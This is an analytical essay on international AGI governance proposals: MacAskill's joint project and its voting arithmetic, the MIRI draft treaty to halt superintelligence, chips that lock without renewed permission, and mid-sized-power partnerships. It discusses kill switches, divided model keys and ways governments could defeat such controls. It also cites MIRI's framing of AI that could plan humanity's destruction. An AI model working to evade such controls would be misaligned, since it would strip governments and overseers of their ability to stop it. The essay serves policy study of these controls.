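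Members would stop training frontier models independently. Under the draft treaty in the proposal's appendix, any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP that a member conducts outside the project would need the project's approval, as well as checks that the model could do little to automate AI research. That limit is 100 times the EU's threshold. At a realistic training speed, 100,000 H100 chips would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

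Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they stayed below that limit and did not attack members. They would get cheap, restricted access to models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would stop all AI-related trade with countries that were not in good standing.

### Whether the United States would need anyone's consent

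Countries would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Countries in good standing would share 10 per cent. The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to other countries and to companies, but companies would get no votes.

Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. The treaty's list of major decisions includes choosing the developer, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty, but not starting a training run. The United States could therefore start one against the wishes of every other member.

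In MacAskill's summary of the plan, a major decision needs two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States can block a decision on its own, because the others hold at most 48 per cent of the votes if all the equity carries votes. Any four of the nine founders can also block a decision, however little they have invested, because six have to agree.

The United States and five other founders would pass the second test but could fail the first. If the eight smaller founders hold equal shares, each has just under 1.9 per cent, so the six countries together have 61.4 per cent and would need about 5 more points from other countries. All nine founders together have only 67 per cent, so if no country outside the nine supported a decision, any one founder could block it.

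The result changes if some of the equity carries no vote. Companies' shares are non-voting, and the proposal leaves open whether the 10 per cent for countries in good standing carries votes.

| Equity that carries votes | Two thirds of it | US alone (52) | US and five founders (61.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 points | 66.7 | Fails | Fails |
| 90, without the share for countries in good standing | 60 | Fails | Passes |
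| 77, if companies buy everything for sale | 51.3 | Passes | Passes |
| 67, with the founders' shares alone | 44.7 | Passes | Passes |

Once 22 percentage points carry no vote, the United States alone has two thirds of the remaining votes. It would probably start in that position, because the project would not yet have sold any of the 23 per cent.

The rule about founders would then be the only voting check on the United States, but the draft treaty omits it and requires only two thirds of the vote share. The United States could therefore deploy a model or rewrite the treaty without any other government's consent. MacAskill published the plan as work in progress and expected many details to be wrong, so this may be an oversight. Adding the founders' rule to the treaty would fix it. Alternatively, members could require two thirds of all equity, including voteless and unsold shares, which the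 United States could not reach alone with its 52 per cent.

Members of the treaty are supposed to agree, by two thirds of the votes, on a "responsible scaling policy", a set of safety conditions for developing more capable models. The treaty has no fallback rule for the period before they agree, so training could presumably begin without a policy.

MacAskill intends the treaty as an interim arrangement, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat also began under interim terms. The American company Comsat held about 61 per cent of the votes at first, and the permanent agreements of 1973 capped any member's vote at 40 per cent. The smaller founders of an AGI project may not win a similar concession, because the United States might need its partners least just after the project succeeds.

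### Kill switches and divided keys

Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, and MacAskill worries that an American government could seize full control after AGI exists. He therefore proposes two technical safeguards that are not in the draft treaty. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. Each founding country would also hold part of the encrypted model, and nobody could decrypt it unless six of the nine agreed.

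If any founder could use a kill switch alone, it could stop a run that the other eight considered safe. At the 10 per cent error rate in the earlier example of five partners, the chance that at least one of the nine wrongly shuts down a harmless run is 61 per cent. A temporary pause would make such mistakes less damaging, but the proposal has no separate rule for pauses.

In the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill concedes that the United States might reject the switches. He offers a milder variant in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy its own. If the other eight founders had equal shares of the half of the chips outside the United States, one of them could destroy about a sixteenth of the project's computing, which would hardly delay a run. All eight together could roughly double its length.

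For the divided model, he suggests a method such as Shamir's secret sharing. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one does not. To share the number 7 so that any two of three people can recover it, draw the line

y = 7 + 3x

and give each person one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find 7 where x is zero. Someone with a single point can't, because lines through that point can have any slope. To require six of nine founders, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine, and the hidden number would be the key that decrypts the model. Real systems do the sums with remainders, so that even five points reveal nothing about the key.

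Divided keys protect a stored model better than a running one. Ordinary hardware has to decrypt the weights to use them, and whoever controls the hardware could then copy them.

Sharing also risks leaks. Intelsat's members shared all their technical information. One reply in the discussion of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* suggests that an AGI project could share less and distribute encrypted pieces of the weights among its founders.

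A government that had decided to seize a data centre could also defeat a kill switch by cutting its connection first. Aarne and Petrie propose a safer design, in which the chips stop whenever they fail to receive fresh permission.

### Why the United States and its partners might join

MacAskill chose 52 per cent because he thinks the United States would refuse to have less influence. He accepts that the plan underrepresents most of the world's population, but thinks the most likely alternative is American AGI that other countries have no say over. China could join by buying equity. Taiwan would not be a founder, partly to make Chinese membership more likely. If all the equity carried votes, China could not block a major decision alone, even if it bought all 23 per cent.

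The United States would gain partners to share the cost, researchers who might not work on a purely American project, and priority access to advanced chips. Its partners could also threaten to withhold chip-making machines or sell them to China. MacAskill argues that these threats need not be very credible, since the United States would still control most of what happened. That control helps explain why Washington might agree, but it gives the partners less reason to join, because they would be paying for influence that the United States could often override.

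A joint project could also be slow and bureaucratic and fall behind its competitors. MacAskill proposes starting with a small group, as Intelsat did, and letting the United States make most decisions alone. This addresses the problem of speed but makes the United States dominant. He has become more hesitant about a joint project since first writing about it, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to build AI that does what people intend.

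### The MIRI draft for a halt

Scher and colleagues think no one should build superintelligence yet, alone or jointly. They define it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and they argue that no one knows how to make such a system safe. Under their proposal, people could keep using existing models, but new training would face strict limits.

| Computing used | Rule |
|---|---|
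| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, except for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars that the technical body authorises |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned, with the same exceptions |

The cap is low even by the standards of 2025, when training DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into a monitored facility. Running at a realistic speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the lower limit and about five years to reach the cap.

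An Executive Council governs the agreement. Its only initial members are the United States and China, and it acts only when both agree. A Brazilian laboratory that wanted to train a language model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP would have to submit its code and data for review, and either the American or the Chinese inspector could refuse the run. Brazil would have no vote. The Council can admit more members, but each new member adds a veto. Scher and colleagues argue that a small Council allows the agreement to be changed quickly and reflects where power over AI already lies.

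Each Council member can also veto decisions by the agreement's technical body. If that body pauses a run because the model shows worrying abilities, either the United States or China could apparently overrule the pause. So both countries would have to accept a run before it started, but either one might be able to keep it going. The low cap at least limits how capable the model could become.

If waiting would be a security risk, the technical body's Director-General can immediately change the computing limits, the size of cluster that needs monitoring or the scope of banned research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. For example, suppose new evidence on 1 March shows that a run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP can produce a dangerous model, and the Director-General lowers the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP that day. If the United States approves the change but China does not, the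 cap returns to 10²⁴ on 31 March.

A deadlock thus favours the more tolerant country, although the limit that then returns is already strict. Keeping the emergency cap until both countries agreed to lift it would be safer in theory, but either could then use a false alarm to hold back the other's industry. The draft also leaves unclear whether a Council member could veto the change before the 30 days ended, and whether the Director-General could reissue it.

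The cap would weaken if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After about two years of deadlock, developers could do under the same cap roughly what used to take ten times as much computing. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into better training methods. They admit that such bans are normally a bad idea, but think computing limits alone would fail.

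### Suspicion between the two Council members

Any party can raise a concern about another, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that does not settle the matter, it goes to the Council. This is much faster than most procedures in the older partnerships. However, the Council's members have to agree before it finds a violation or orders a surprise inspection, so China or the United States, as a member, could block both in its own case.

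The draft models its inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention has the opposite default. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours, and the accused country takes no part in the vote. Scher and colleagues rely instead on each side's intelligence services, which can use satellites and informants without a vote.

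As a last resort, Article XII allows any party with credible evidence to act alone to stop superintelligence. That party may sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre, and the others promise not to retaliate if the attack is proportionate. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, although a Council member could presumably veto a finding against itself. This right to act alone favours the more cautious party, whereas such rights in the other agreements usually favour the party more tolerant of risk.

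Scher and colleagues reply that states would defend themselves anyway, and that clear rules strengthen deterrence and make abuse less likely. This is plausible when a small state hides a data centre, but much less reassuring between two nuclear powers if one might be mistaken about what the other is training.

A country can leave with 12 months' notice, but must give up or disable its large clusters. The authors mention stronger options that they left out of the text, including kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips.

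The authors concede that, as of mid-2025, neither country was worried enough to sign such a treaty. They suggest working toward one in stages, starting with joint declarations, warnings of large runs and secure channels between officials. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 resembles one of those early steps, though nothing suggests that either government sees it as a step toward a halt.

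Many American readers would object to giving up a technological lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so they see little value in a halt that doesn't bind both countries. Another objection is that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues answer that a race could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence, which they consider the greater danger to freedom.

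### Chips that stop without permission

Treaties usually depend on governments to carry them out. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes having hardware do some of that work. A second processor would sit between each AI chip and the outside world, inside a sealed case. It could report how much computing a training run had used without revealing the model, and block computations that broke its rules. Opening the case would erase the secret keys stored inside and could also disable the chip.

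The same processor could address the weakness in divided keys by encrypting a model's weights before they left the chip, so that only other approved chips could run them. The machine's owner would then have no readable copy to steal, provided that the seal held.

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, a small group of major states or blocs approves the rules. Every approver must sign a change, but a majority can extend the current rules when they expire, perhaps every three months. Without an extension, the chips lock. For example, if one of five states rejects a new test for runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the test is not adopted, but a majority can still extend the current rules when they expire on 31 March.

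| Signatures by 31 March | What the chips do next |
|---|---|
| All five sign the new rules | Follow the new rules |
| Four sign the new rules, and at least three renew the old ones | Follow the old rules |
| Four sign the new rules, but only two renew the old ones | Lock |

One state can therefore block a stricter rule, so the most risk-tolerant approver sets the limit, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. But any three cautious states can respond by refusing to renew, which would stop the tolerant state's chips. They lack this option in most agreements. The threat is very blunt, because their own chips would stop at the same time, including those that hospitals rely on.

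In the k-of-n variant, four of the five could adopt the test without the fifth. Major states would probably dislike this, since a coalition could write rules aimed at one country's chips or models. Each would want enough votes to block a change alone. Some states might still accept the variant if they were unsure whether they would be in the majority.

### Hostage-taking and the stricter fallback

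If renewal also needed every signature, any approver could demand concessions by threatening to lock the world's AI chips. The threat would be least risky for an approver that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips. Majority renewal is meant to prevent this, but it doesn't help much in a small group, since any two of three approvers can still threaten the third.

Renewal can also be made too easy. If it needed only one signature, one approver could secretly renew the old rule for its own data centres after all the approvers had adopted a stricter one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could prove which version they are running. Another remedy is to keep each state's signing key in a device that numbers its signatures and refuses to produce conflicting ones.

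They also consider accepting the veto as desirable, because developing powerful AI affects everyone and arguably should require every major state's consent. The veto would be easier to accept if it applied only to chips used for research, because hospitals and companies could then keep running approved models during a dispute.

A later version of the chips could fall back to a stricter set of rules instead of locking. Small clusters could still run anything, and larger ones could run models that the approvers had already accepted as safe. A failed negotiation would then stop new frontier training without switching off existing services. States might also accept k-of-n voting more readily, because losing a vote would harm them less. But Aarne and Petrie expect this fallback to be very hard to build at first, so early chips would probably have to lock.

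### Whether states would stay in

Critics of AI treaties argue that each side would be tempted to leave first and win the race. Aarne and Petrie test this objection with a simple model of two rival blocs. They assume that winning is worth about 1.5 times as much to a bloc as keeping the present balance of power, and that leaving first raises its chance of winning to 75 per cent. Under these assumptions, they find that a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe in the race could be enough to keep both blocs in the treaty.

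A rougher version of their calculation shows what this depends on. Let the present balance be worth 1 and winning be worth W, and count both losing and catastrophe as 0. If p is the chance of winning and c the chance of catastrophe, leaving pays only when

(1 − c) × p × W > 1.

With their figures, a government no longer benefits from leaving once c exceeds 11 per cent. If it values winning at three times the present balance, c has to exceed 56 per cent. The stability of any of these agreements therefore depends heavily on how much leaders think they could gain from winning, and leaders who expect AGI to bring lasting dominance would be the hardest to keep in.

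Aarne and Petrie lean towards agreements in which chips only report violations rather than enforce the rules themselves. If one bloc breaks such an agreement, the other can respond at once. If the chips enforced the rules, a bloc could secretly defeat its own controls, race ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted, and refuse to sign the update that would lift those restrictions. States that make their own chips could also leave the agreement gradually by producing some without the controls. Hardware that can withstand tampering by governments is also difficult to build, and older chips without it would still need tracking.

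### Partnerships without the United States or China

Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that could build frontier models together. The members would pool chips and hope to attract researchers home. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The partnership could begin with rented computing but should reduce its use of machines that outsiders own or host, because those outsiders could stop the work.

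The proposed treaties promise members both collective governance and guaranteed access to AI. The argument for pooling doesn't depend on a particular voting rule. However, the two promises can conflict when some members want to veto a model's release on safety grounds, because a veto would deny the others the access they were guaranteed. Partners could settle this by guaranteeing access to models that have passed an outside test and requiring consent for all others.

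On safety, Abecassis and colleagues see reliability as a way to compete, because valuable industries want to trust AI tools before using them widely. This gives members a commercial reason to agree on tests. But a bank's test for costly mistakes would not show whether a model could help someone build a weapon, so members would still need a common threshold for that risk.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, and others have called for a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The comparison doesn't settle how members would vote. At CERN, each member state has one vote and most decisions need a simple majority, so Germany, which pays about a fifth of the budget, can be outvoted by smaller contributors. If the AI laboratory instead took EuroHPC's legal form and copied its voting rules, the European Commission would have a veto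 over every board decision.

CERN is also a poor guide to handling dangerous results. Its founding convention keeps it out of military work and requires it to publish its findings or make them generally available. An AI laboratory that followed the same publication rule could release its model weights to everyone, including people its members would never have approved as users. The founders would need to decide separately who can authorise a release and whether one objection can block it.
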